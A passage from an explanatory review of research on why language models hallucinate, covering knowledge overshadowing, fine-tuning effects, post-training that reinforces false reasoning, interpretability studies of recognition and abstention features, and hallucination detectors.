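*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*_c)

where *P* is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and *P*_c are constants. Each doubling of the imbalance should therefore add the same number of percentage points. They fitted formulas of the same form for model size and for relative length, which is high when the prompts share a lot of text and differ in only a few tokens. The formulas then predicted hallucination rates in fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% where the true rate is 50%.

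The formula can only hold over a limited range, because the rate cannot exceed 100% if the model does at least as well on the common prompts as on the rare ones. The 2024 results also fit it imperfectly. When Llama-2-7B was tested on the time of an event, raising the ratio from 25:1 to 50:1 added 8.4 percentage points to the rate, and doubling it again added 11.7. The evidence on model size is weaker still. In the 2024 tests with random tokens, the average rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model tested (160 million parameters) and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion), but at 100:1 the smallest had the higher rate. The 2025 formula for size combines several model families, so other differences between them may account for part of the trend.

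In all these experiments, the rare fact was in the training data, and there is some evidence that the models had stored it. The 2025 paper includes a decoding method that runs the prompt *X* and a copy *X*′ without the neglected words, then scores each candidate token *y* by log *p*(*y*|*X*) − log *p*(*y*|*X*′). This removes much of the advantage that the common answer gets from the shared wording. For Llama-2-7b-chat, it raised accuracy on the times of events from 41.4% to 65.0%. The method would be unlikely to recover so many correct answers if the model had stored nothing about them. At least some overshadowed facts are therefore stored but not recalled, even though the wrong answer is typical of pattern completion. The same error can occur when the fact is in the prompt rather than the weights. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it gave a 0%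 chance that the cat was alive, but when they surrounded the word "dead" with a longer description of the experiment, the answer became 50%.

Overshadowing is only indirect evidence about missing facts. With no rare examples, *P* has no finite value and the formula gives no rate. The experiments did not test whether a model would give the common answer even more readily without a competitor, though that seems reasonable to expect. The closest case in the 2024 paper involves OLMo, a model whose training corpus is public. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the corpus and none of female ones. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo named two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and a journalist, but it also correctly named Fei-Fei Li. The corpus evidently contained some relevant facts despite the count of zero.

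### New facts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets researchers add facts to a model whose behaviour they have already measured. Zucchet and colleagues used it to teach a model about new invented people. Accuracy on the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones, and the drop was larger when more people were added. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped accuracy recover later but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small feed-forward network without attention, trained to link random vectors, showed the same collapse. The researchers therefore attribute most of the damage to changes in the associations that the feed-forward layers store.

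The result was different for facts the network had only partly learned. In another run, 8,000 people appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000, and the network reached only about 50% accuracy on the rarer group. Further training on that group raised its accuracy to nearly 70% without a sudden collapse. Strengthening partly learned associations seems to be much easier than adding new ones.

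Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had already observed similar damage in a large pretrained model, Google's PaLM 2-S. They could not inspect its training data, so they tested each fact with ten prompts, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. A fact counted as unknown if none of these answers was correct. Such a fact might be absent from the training data, under-learned or merely hard to recall. After fine-tuning on other facts, though, the models still answered only a few percent of the unknown ones correctly.

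The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell in proportion to their number:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned/all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned/all examples)

This equation accounted for 86% of the variation. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything scores about 36.4%. Stopping training early avoided most of the loss. In the most extreme test, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

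The model had certainly stored the facts in those questions before. Their loss could mean that training had overwritten them, as in Zucchet and colleagues' network, or that the model had learned to ignore the subject, as in the theory of Ghosal and colleagues, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

Teaching a model new facts may also lead it to give them as answers where they do not belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Sun and colleagues in which newly taught answers became much more probable even in unrelated contexts. A small amount of late training can therefore make an answer a statistical attractor, even if it was not prominent in the original corpus.

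### A default answer for unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning can also change what a model does when it has no answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, follow the same reasoning as the birthplace example above. A model that cannot learn the individual answers to unfamiliar examples minimises its loss with a single distribution for all of them:

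*P*_unf = argmin over *P* of Σ *L*(*P*, *s*_i)

Here *L* is the loss, and the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples with their target answers *s*_i. *P*_unf is a guess that does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to this guess on other unfamiliar questions.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, each on a different set of multiple-choice questions. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second set kept the same familiar questions, but the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar ones and C for the other half. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even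 spread over the four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on quiz questions with free-form answers, replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The model then abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. A second model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to random questions. It abstained at the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the number of abstentions in the training data does not explain the effect. The first model must have had internal information that distinguished familiar from unfamiliar questions, and fine-tuning connected that information to the reply "I don't know".

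Rewards similarly influenced whether a model guessed. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but learned to abstain on them when abstaining scored 0. With a score of 0 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%. This threshold is much like the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues later proposed.

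Differences in training data probably explain why the model of Kang and colleagues made a blind guess while the network trained on the invented population gave overconfident answers about strangers. Every person in that population appeared many times, and the network eventually learned nearly all of them, so late in training its loss depended little on how it handled a name without stored attributes. The fine-tuning data of Kang and colleagues kept including questions the model could not answer, which favoured making a good guess. Real training text also contains many names that appear only once, which should push a model towards calibrated guesses about strangers, though neither experiment tested this directly.

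### False statements that post-training reinforces

So far, we have treated every training fact as true, at least within its invented world. That assumption fails in current post-training, because models learn from text they generate themselves. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. If the answer is correct, training makes the whole text more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning.

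Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked false statements in the reasoning of six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They trained the models on quiz questions and on questions about a collection of articles and stories. They extracted false statements from reasoning that led to a correct answer, turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false claim as an option, and tested the model at several stages of training. They then compared the average rate at which the model chose the false claim after it first appeared in training with the rate just before. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for false statements used in training, but by only 0.17 for those from reasoning about questions outside the training set, so a general increase in the models' confidence cannot explain the difference.

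Many of these statements came from reasoning in which the model tried out a claim and then retracted it. Retraction made almost no difference on the quiz questions, where the gains differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect was stronger for hard questions, perhaps because of how the training method calculates rewards. It compares each answer's reward with those of the model's other answers to the same question, then divides the difference by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a single correct answer gets a weight of about 2.6, but each of seven correct answers gets only about 0.4. A rare correct answer to a hard question, along with the false statements that came with it, therefore has a large influence on the model's weights.

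When "None of the above" was the correct answer, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had reinforced the false claim. A model that picks a false claim from a list of options may not produce it unprompted. But the probability of generating the claims also rose sharply, which suggests that the effect is not limited to multiple choice.

A model that has memorised an invented claim may later repeat it consistently and with confidence. The network would be retrieving something it had stored, so an observer would find nothing missing and no failure of recall. The claim need not be prominent in the pre-training corpus, or even appear there, so a researcher who looks only at that corpus to explain the hallucination could miss its source.

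### Removing facts from a real corpus

Researchers can also delete chosen facts from real text before training. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports such an experiment with C4, a large collection of web pages. The researchers sampled quiz questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all those documents and trained a new model. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that had many relevant documents but changed little on questions that had few, which the original model had mostly answered wrongly.

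The experiment is good evidence that the model's knowledge came from the documents. But accuracy does not show which wrong answers replaced the right ones, and those answers could be used to compare the two accounts. Repeating the experiment with a newer model and recording the wrong answers would be very informative, but no one seems to have done this.

Deleting a fact is also harder than removing the examples that state it. *TRAK* (2023), which introduces a method for estimating which training examples influence an output, tested 50 facts that a small model always got wrong before fine-tuning and always got right afterwards. Repeating the fine-tuning without the examples that stated these facts was expected to produce very low accuracy, but the model's behaviour did not change significantly. Removing the examples that the method selected did change it. The facts may have remained because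 other examples conveyed them indirectly, or because the model had already stored them in a form that fine-tuning made accessible.

Invented populations avoid this problem but leave out other features of real text. Zucchet and colleagues made all cities equally common, so their experiment cannot test whether wrong answers tend to be prominent ones. Zhang and colleagues made some answers prominent but kept the rarer facts in the data. A new experiment could combine the two conditions by making some birthplaces more common than others and leaving some people out of the training data. If the network guessed mainly from the relation, it would mostly name the capital when given one of the missing people. If it relied mainly on overlap between names, it would often name the birthplace of somebody with a similar name.

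The error rates of a network with 44 million parameters cannot be used to estimate those of a deployed model, which has far more capacity, more varied data and usually some training in abstention. But the small network became overconfident about people absent from its training data, even though all its training text was true and nobody had rewarded it for guessing. It was less confident about these people than about those in the data, but this could not lead it to answer "I don't know" because the biographies contained no such reply. In larger, post-trained models, researchers can change such internal signs of unfamiliarity and see whether the model still answers.

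## Interventions inside the network: the recall path and the decision to answer

Researchers mainly use four techniques to intervene in a running model, and a positive result proves something different for each.

Patching copies a hidden state, or the output of one component, from one run of the model into another. If the second run's answer shifts toward the first run's answer, the copied vector carries information that can affect the answer. Attention blocking stops one token from attending to another. If the original answer becomes less likely, that connection contributed to it. If nothing changes, the connection may still have contributed, since another route can sometimes replace it.

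A sparse autoencoder is a separate, shallow network that rewrites each hidden state *x* as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*(*j*) · *d*(*j*)

Here *d*(*j*) is the fixed direction of feature *j*, *a*(*j*) is how strongly that feature is active in this hidden state, and *b* is a constant vector. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features, so most of the *a*(*j*) are zero. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, but this evidence is only correlational. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the features as unlabelled linear probes (simple classifiers that read a hidden state) and notes that they need not be exhaustive. A network may therefore contain information for which the autoencoder has no feature.

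Steering adds a multiple of such a direction to the hidden state, replacing *x* with *x* + α*d*(*j*). If the answer changes, the direction can influence it. This does not prove that the model normally uses the direction, because steering may push the hidden state much further than any real prompt would. If removing the direction makes the behaviour disappear, that is better evidence of normal use.

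### Early-site and late-site errors

Geva and colleagues traced the recall path for correct answers only. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to wrong answers in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They used about 80,000 prompts that stop just before the answer, such as "The capital city of France is", and tested Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. At the last token of the subject, they converted each MLP's output into token scores and recorded the correct answer's best rank across all layers. For most prompts that a model completed correctly, the answer had reached the top 1% of the vocabulary, which for Llama-2 means the top 320 tokens.

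The wrong answers fell into two groups. In early-site errors, the correct answer never reached the top 1%, which suggests that the lower MLP layers added too little knowledge about the subject. In late-site errors, the correct answer reached the top 1%, but attention heads in the upper layers selected another attribute. The first version of the paper, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (2024), uses these names, and the later version calls them "knowledge enrichment" and "answer extraction" hallucinations.

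Early-site errors made up 22.1% of the errors in Llama-2, 30.2% in Pythia and 67.3% in GPT-J. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may have less knowledge of the world than the newer models, but that does not obviously explain the difference. GPT-J completed 26.6% of its prompts correctly and Pythia 24.8%, although the two sets of prompts differed slightly.

To test the causes, the researchers added random noise to the subject's token vectors and kept the cases where the model then preferred the correct answer to its original wrong one. They then swapped the outputs of single components between the original and noisy runs. The most influential outputs came from lower MLPs at the subject for early-site errors, and from upper attention layers at the last token for late-site errors. The two groups, which were defined by ranks, therefore also differ in which components cause the error. However,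 because random noise contains no facts, it can help the correct answer just by weakening the wrong one, so the experiment is better at locating the source of the wrong answer than at locating a stored correct one.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much they depend on the subject. Adding noise to the subject failed to make the model prefer the correct answer in 86% of samples for early-site errors, compared with 45% for late-site errors, as would be expected if the subject contributed little to the score in early-site errors. In late-site errors, the wrong answer was strongly associated with the subject. The average association, measured by the similarity of input vectors, was 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one, compared with 0.81 and 0.47 in early-site errors. The paper also concludes that the models were less certain when they made early-site errors, but its table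 gives these errors a slightly lower entropy (4.54 against 4.76), which suggests the models were more certain.

Late-site errors may be retrieval failures, since the correct answer was among the attributes that the MLPs had raised, but a place in the top 1% of tokens is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact. When asked where someone was born, a model that has learned only that the person is French may rank "Paris" among its top 320 tokens. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that converting intermediate outputs into token scores only approximates what they encode, especially in early layers.

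Early-site errors are closer to the case of a missing fact. In the first version's example, the model answered "January" for Orica, an Australian company, when the correct answer was "Australia". The researchers took the most probable capitalised word as the answer, and a phrase such as "was founded in" can lead to a month as naturally as to a country. "January" may thus have been an ordinary continuation of the wording that did not fit the question the researchers had in mind. If so, the example only seems to contradict the claim that invented answers have the right type.

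Yu and colleagues also tried to repair both stages by fine-tuning the models to raise the right answer in the MLP outputs and to favour it over the wrong one in the attention outputs. On reworded questions from a set of Google queries, Llama-2 then reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and it kept more of its earlier correct answers (95.5% against 82.3%). Because the training data contained the correct answers, the improvement does not show that the models had already stored these facts.

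A model can fail to use a fact even when the prompt supplies it. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* examines this failure with graphs and tables written out as text. When the models hallucinated, their feed-forward layers consistently failed to represent the supplied facts, and the models fell back on their parametric knowledge. The role of attention varied more between tasks. Because these models had access to the right answer, their errors resemble late-site errors more than invented facts about people a model doesn't know.

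### Wrong answers with and without a link to the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by how much they depend on the subject, whether or not the correct answer appears along the way. They asked two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of real people. They chose these relations partly because the answers are hard to guess from the look of a name. Each model answered 12,293 questions with greedy decoding.

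For every answer, the researchers blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They used the average change for correct answers as a threshold. They classified wrong answers above it as associated hallucinations, because these depended strongly on what the model had learned about the subject, and wrong answers below it as unassociated hallucinations.

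The paper illustrates the two kinds with birthplaces. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is probably using a strong link between Obama and the city, which would have given the right answer to a question about his career. If the model says that Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born in Portland, her name has contributed little to the answer.

LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. About 84% of its errors were therefore unassociated. The proportions depended heavily on the subject's popularity, which the researchers estimated from monthly Wikipedia page views:

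| Popularity of the subject | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three groups | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest of three groups | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Only about one error in a hundred was associated for the least popular people, compared with about three in ten for the most popular. Page views do not show whether a particular fact was in the training data, but missing and under-learned facts should be most common among obscure people. Most errors about them depended little on the name, as pattern completion from the relation predicts. In the sum *S* + *R*, the subject's share *S* is small, so the relation's share *R* determines the answer.

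Measurements along the recall path support this reading. In the middle layers, the subject's hidden states were about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, and attention carried less information from them to the last token. The last token's hidden states therefore stayed more alike across questions. At layer 25, their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations. The output probabilities were also spread over more possible answers.

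An answer is "unassociated" if the name had less effect on it than on an average correct answer, so the name may still have had some effect. These results are therefore compatible with the overconfident answers about strangers that Zucchet and colleagues observed, which probably came from overlapping names. Associated errors made up only 1% of the answers about obscure people. They should be common in that group if a surname can create a strong dependence without any knowledge of the person, for example when the model invents a father with the same surname.

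Associated hallucinations are much like knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent fact displaces a rarer one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* also attributes hallucinations in general to frequent but false associations that outweigh the correct ones. Its method randomises the surrounding text and looks for sequences of words that keep producing the wrong answer. The explanation is plausible when a model says Obama was born in Chicago, but it does not require a missing fact, since his actual birthplace appears in many documents.

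### Detecting the errors and training abstention

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether any signal inside or outside the network could separate wrong answers from right ones. They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

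They trained three classifiers on information from the network and also tried two simple measures, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject. Each training set contained 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| What the detector uses | AUROC, associated | AUROC, unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
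| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All the detectors worked fairly well on unassociated hallucinations, but two of them were no better than chance on associated ones. Agreement among five sampled answers per question showed a similar gap, with an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones.

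In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the model to abstain, one on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations and the other on 1,000 associated ones. Both copies also trained on 1,000 correct answers, which the researchers left unchanged. The first copy abstained on 82% of new unassociated cases. The second abstained on only 33% of new associated cases and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

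The first copy also abstained on 28% of associated hallucinations, close to its rate of 29.5% on questions that the original model had answered correctly. By a rough calculation for the full set of questions, training in abstention would cut unassociated hallucinations, which are guesses about unfamiliar subjects, from 7,381 to about 1,300. Associated hallucinations, which are confident errors about familiar subjects, would fall only from 1,406 to about 1,000, so their share of all errors would rise from 16% to 43%. The model would also lose about 1,000 correct answers.

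The 82% result is good evidence for one part of the retrieval-failure account. One pass through 2,000 examples could hardly teach a model which of thousands of other people it lacks facts about. More likely, the hidden states already differed consistently between known and unknown people, and fine-tuning connected this difference to abstention, as in the experiments of Kang and colleagues. The base model therefore had a usable sign that its subject contributed little.

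### How far the labels decide the result

The comparison is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues defined associated hallucinations by the effect of blocking attention to the subject, so these hallucinations depend on that attention by definition. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that they also disturbed the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, which they had not done when labelling the hallucinations. These interventions also had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations, and weaker effects on unassociated ones.

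This reply answers only part of the objection. The subject's hidden state influences the answer mainly through the attention that the labelling procedure blocks, so if blocking that attention has a large effect, disturbing the hidden state probably will too. The labels may also affect the results for answer probability. Blocking the subject can shift more probability when the model puts most of it on one name than when it spreads it over many, so confident errors are more likely to pass the threshold.

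But the labels do not settle the main question of whether right and wrong answers with equally strong links to the subject look different inside the network. The best classifier for detecting such a difference in the hidden states scored only 0.69. This is above chance, so the hidden states carry some information about correctness, but not enough for reliable detection. The two kinds of hallucination are also separated by a single threshold on a continuous quantity, so two nearly identical errors can get different labels, and many correct answers fall below the threshold that an associated hallucination has to exceed.

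*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests what such classifiers detect. Its classifier for a Llama model initially grouped wrong answers with abstentions, so it might have detected only that the model was about to abstain. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular subjects, it beat the best prediction from the prompt text by 24.94 percentage points. Without the abstentions, the advantage was still 20.76 points, so about 83% of the original advantage came from distinguishing right from wrong among the answers the model attempted.

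Hidden states can thus reveal a good deal about whether answers to a mixed set of questions are correct. This is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' results, because the classifier could succeed mainly on errors with a weak link to the subject. Their results imply that a detector's average score depends on the mix of errors in the test, so a detector that performs well on obscure people may miss an error about Obama.

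### The default reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku

LLaMA-3-8B is a base model, and it guessed because it had not been trained to abstain. Claude 3.5 Haiku also guesses when it continues a text outside its chat format. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answered "Pickleball" and went on to describe the game. In the chat format, its reply was an apology instead. To trace this change, Anthropic's researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the computations of the MLP layers into features. They then drew a graph of how these features influenced one another and the first word of the reply.

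With Batkin, two pathways compete. The relation in the question activates features related to sport, which raise the scores of the names of sports. In parallel, features that are active on almost any chat prompt activate a group that the researchers call "can't answer" features, which raise the score of the first word of an apology. The model therefore abstains by default, without first having to detect that something is missing.

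The tokens in Batkin's name and a general feature for first names strengthen this default by activating "unknown name" features, which promote the "can't answer" features. The "unknown name" features also appear to be active by default for any name. Since nothing suppresses either group in Batkin's case, the model outputs an apology instead of an answer.

Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" groups of features. This weakens the default of abstaining, and the pathway that leads to "Basketball" prevails. The network thus abstains unless it recognises the name, so it does not need to search for an answer and fail to find one before abstaining.

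The researchers tested this explanation by steering. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt weakened the "can't answer" features and led the model to name a sport. When they inhibited the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of his sport. The first result shows how a model that has learned to abstain can still hallucinate. If recognition features are active without a stored answer behind them, they suppress the default refusal, and the model answers anyway. The researchers found signs of this in an error the model made without steering, about the papers of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

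Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model abstain, which the researchers had not expected. The features that recognise Jordan may have continued to inhibit the "can't answer" group. The researchers also had to steer at strengths quite high relative to the features' normal activity, and they conclude that the features and connections they identified capture only part of the mechanism. Each graph describes a single prompt, and the method does not explain why an attention head reads from one token rather than another.

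### Recognition features in Gemma and Llama

The idea of a recognition signal came from a broader study of open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model gave at least two correct attributes and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong, and they left out the cases in between. "Unknown" therefore includes facts that were missing from the training data, poorly learned, or learned but not recalled. Lucky guesses can also put a subject in the wrong class.

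At the last token of each name, they looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active for one class and not the other. The score of a feature for known subjects was

*s*(known) = *f*(known) − *f*(unknown)

where *f* is the share of subjects in the class for which the feature is active. A score of 1 would mean that it is active for all known subjects and no unknown ones. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown subjects. To find general features, they took each one's lowest score across the four kinds of subject and chose those for which this was highest. The best features appeared in the middle layers.

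One feature in the 2-billion-parameter model was active for Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second feature responds to names that only resemble familiar ones, which a count of familiar words would not explain.

The researchers also tried the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, the models' cutoff date. As they expected, features for unknown subjects were active more often on these titles, and features for known subjects less often. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data with other meanings or from earlier sources, but using them comes closer to testing missing facts than using questions that a model gets wrong.

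Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the unknown-subject direction made it abstain on nearly all of them, and also on a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-subject direction reduced abstention only slightly on average, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. For comparison, the researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen features.

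The researchers then edited the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-subject direction, and the model abstained much less often. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the model normally uses the direction, because the edit does not push the hidden state to an unusual value. They found similar patterns but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained only on the base model's hidden states, yet the directions affected whether the chat model declined to answer. The base model therefore already represented whether a name was familiar, and post-training apparently connected that representation to a new reply. We would expect this from the loss calculation.

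The directions also affect the recall path. In Gemma, some upper-layer heads that extract attributes paid more attention to known subjects than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-subject direction reduced this attention even for a known subject, and steering with the known-subject direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make abstention more likely and also reduce the information the model extracts from the subject if it answers anyway. The unassociated hallucinations in LLaMA, which depend little on the subject, could arise in the same way, but Cheang and colleagues did not look for these directions, so the link between the two studies is an inference.

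### Familiar names, missing facts and the limits of steering

A model can recognise a person without knowing a particular fact about them. It may have learned a great deal about an athlete's career and nothing about her father's first name. A signal based only on familiarity would switch off abstention when the model is asked for that name, even though it doesn't know the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for a sign of uncertainty about the specific answer. They left out all abstentions and examined a token just before the reply, where information about the whole question may have accumulated. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, one feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732 (chance is 0.5). In ordinary text, the same feature responded to passages about things that were undisclosed or under investigation.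 The model had still answered all of these questions, so this information had not been enough to make it abstain.

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using linear probes. The hidden state at the last token indicates whether a model can recall a particular fact, and this signal improves with model size and amount of training. It would be more useful for deciding when to abstain than recognition of the name alone. But a probe cannot show whether the network uses this information.

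The same problem affects steering. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the hidden states themselves. If such a vector is perpendicular to the original hidden state, the sum has a cosine similarity of 2/√5, or about 0.89, with the added direction, so the new state consists mostly of what the researchers added. Gemma abstains under these conditions, which shows that the direction can trigger abstention, but not that it is the usual trigger at its normal strength. The comparison with random features makes a general malfunction less likely. The edited weights provide better evidence that the model normally uses the direction, although removing a direction can also remove other information that shares it.

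Steering with a feature that marks names as unfamiliar made Gemma 2 2B abstain on a known player, but similar steering was not enough to make Claude abstain on Jordan. The experiments used different models, features and steering strengths, so they do not directly contradict each other. They do suggest that such features are only one of several influences on the decision to abstain.

Later researchers have used and questioned these features. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same selection method to make a model forget chosen subjects, with names such as "Harry Potter" as known and the invented "Jaime Vasquez" as unknown. It does not test how a model ordinarily decides to abstain. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines the two main features in Gemma 2 2B and distinguishes the effect of steering them from whether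 the model normally uses them. It also defines abstention more broadly, as any reply that gives no substantive answer because it expresses uncertainty, declines, or rejects the premise. Ferrando and colleagues searched the replies for set phrases, which could miss an unusually worded abstention.

### Whether to answer and which answer to give

The four sports from the earlier example show how the two decisions can fit together. The relation gave football a score of 2.0, basketball 1.8, tennis 1.5 and golf 1.0. Suppose an apology is also an option, with a default score of 5, and recognizing the name lowers that score by 4. These numbers are also invented.

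For an unfamiliar athlete, the model apologizes with a probability of 88%. If a researcher activates recognition artificially, or if the name merely looks familiar, that probability falls to 12%. The probabilities of the sports rise in proportion, to 32% for football, 26% for basketball, 19% for tennis and 12% for golf. Recognition makes an apology less likely without adding any knowledge of the athlete. For a real basketball player whose name adds 4 to the logit for basketball, the correct answer has a probability of 95%.

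The ratio between the probabilities of any two sports depends only on their own scores, because the softmax divides by the same total for both. A failure to abstain can therefore explain why a model that usually apologises for unfamiliar names answered this time, but pattern completion is needed to explain why it said "football". For post-trained models, a full explanation of a hallucination about a missing fact needs both parts. For a base model, which has hardly any tendency to abstain, pattern completion alone may be enough.

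Differences between models also suggest that a model's tendency to answer is partly independent of its knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the Llama model abstained on 62.9% of the PopQA questions, while a Qwen model abstained on 1.7%. A difference in knowledge alone could hardly explain this gap, since the Qwen model would need to have learned the answer to nearly every question. A classifier also predicted the Llama model's abstentions better from its hidden states than from the prompt text, by 18.44 percentage points on PopQA and 25.43 on the quiz questions of TriviaQA.

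The recall path and the decision to answer are not completely separate in a real network. Gemma's recognition features also change how strongly the upper layers attend to the subject, so if they activate for an unfamiliar name, they may affect which answer the model gives as well as whether it answers. For example, if the name resembles that of a famous tennis player, stronger attention to it might favour tennis over football. Steering experiments could measure how often this happens by recording the probability of each sport as well as whether the model abstains.

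## Hidden-state measurements: whether wrong answers are attractors

Pushing a hidden state, as in the steering experiments, can also help test whether a wrong answer is an attractor in the dynamical-systems sense.

### Attractors and basins

Apply the following rule repeatedly to a number *x*:

*x*(next) = *x* + 0.5(*x* − *x*³)

From 0.2, the rule leads to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94, and then ever closer to 1. From −0.2, it leads to −1 in the same way. Both 1 and −1 are attractors, and the basin of each is the set of starting points that lead to it. Between −1.5 and 1.5, all positive numbers lie in the basin of 1 and all negative numbers in the basin of −1. If a disturbance moves *x* from 1 to 0.6, *x* returns to 1, but if it moves *x* to −0.1, *x* ends up at −1.

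Some memory models are designed to have attractors. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that store patterns as minima of an energy function. To recall a pattern, the network starts from an input and lowers the energy until it reaches a minimum.

In a transformer, the hidden state takes the place of *x*, but the rule changes from layer to layer. It also changes from one token to the next, because the text that the model attends to grows. Researchers can still check whether hidden states draw together over a stretch of layers. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, call a layer contractive in a region if, for every hidden state *h* there,

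‖*f*(*h*) − *μ*(*ℓ* + 1)‖ ≤ *α*‖*h* − *μ*(*ℓ*)‖, with *α* < 1

where *f* is the layer's computation and *μ*(*ℓ*) is the centre of the region at layer *ℓ*. If *α* is 0.8, ten such layers reduce any initial distance to at most 11% of its size.

Similar prompts start with similar hidden states, which may stay close even if every layer moves them slightly apart, so a cluster of hidden states does not prove contraction. Calling a wrong answer an "attractor" is therefore only a metaphor until someone disturbs the hidden states behind it, finds that they return, and measures how large a disturbance stops them from returning.

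### Codes for 1,600 invented entities

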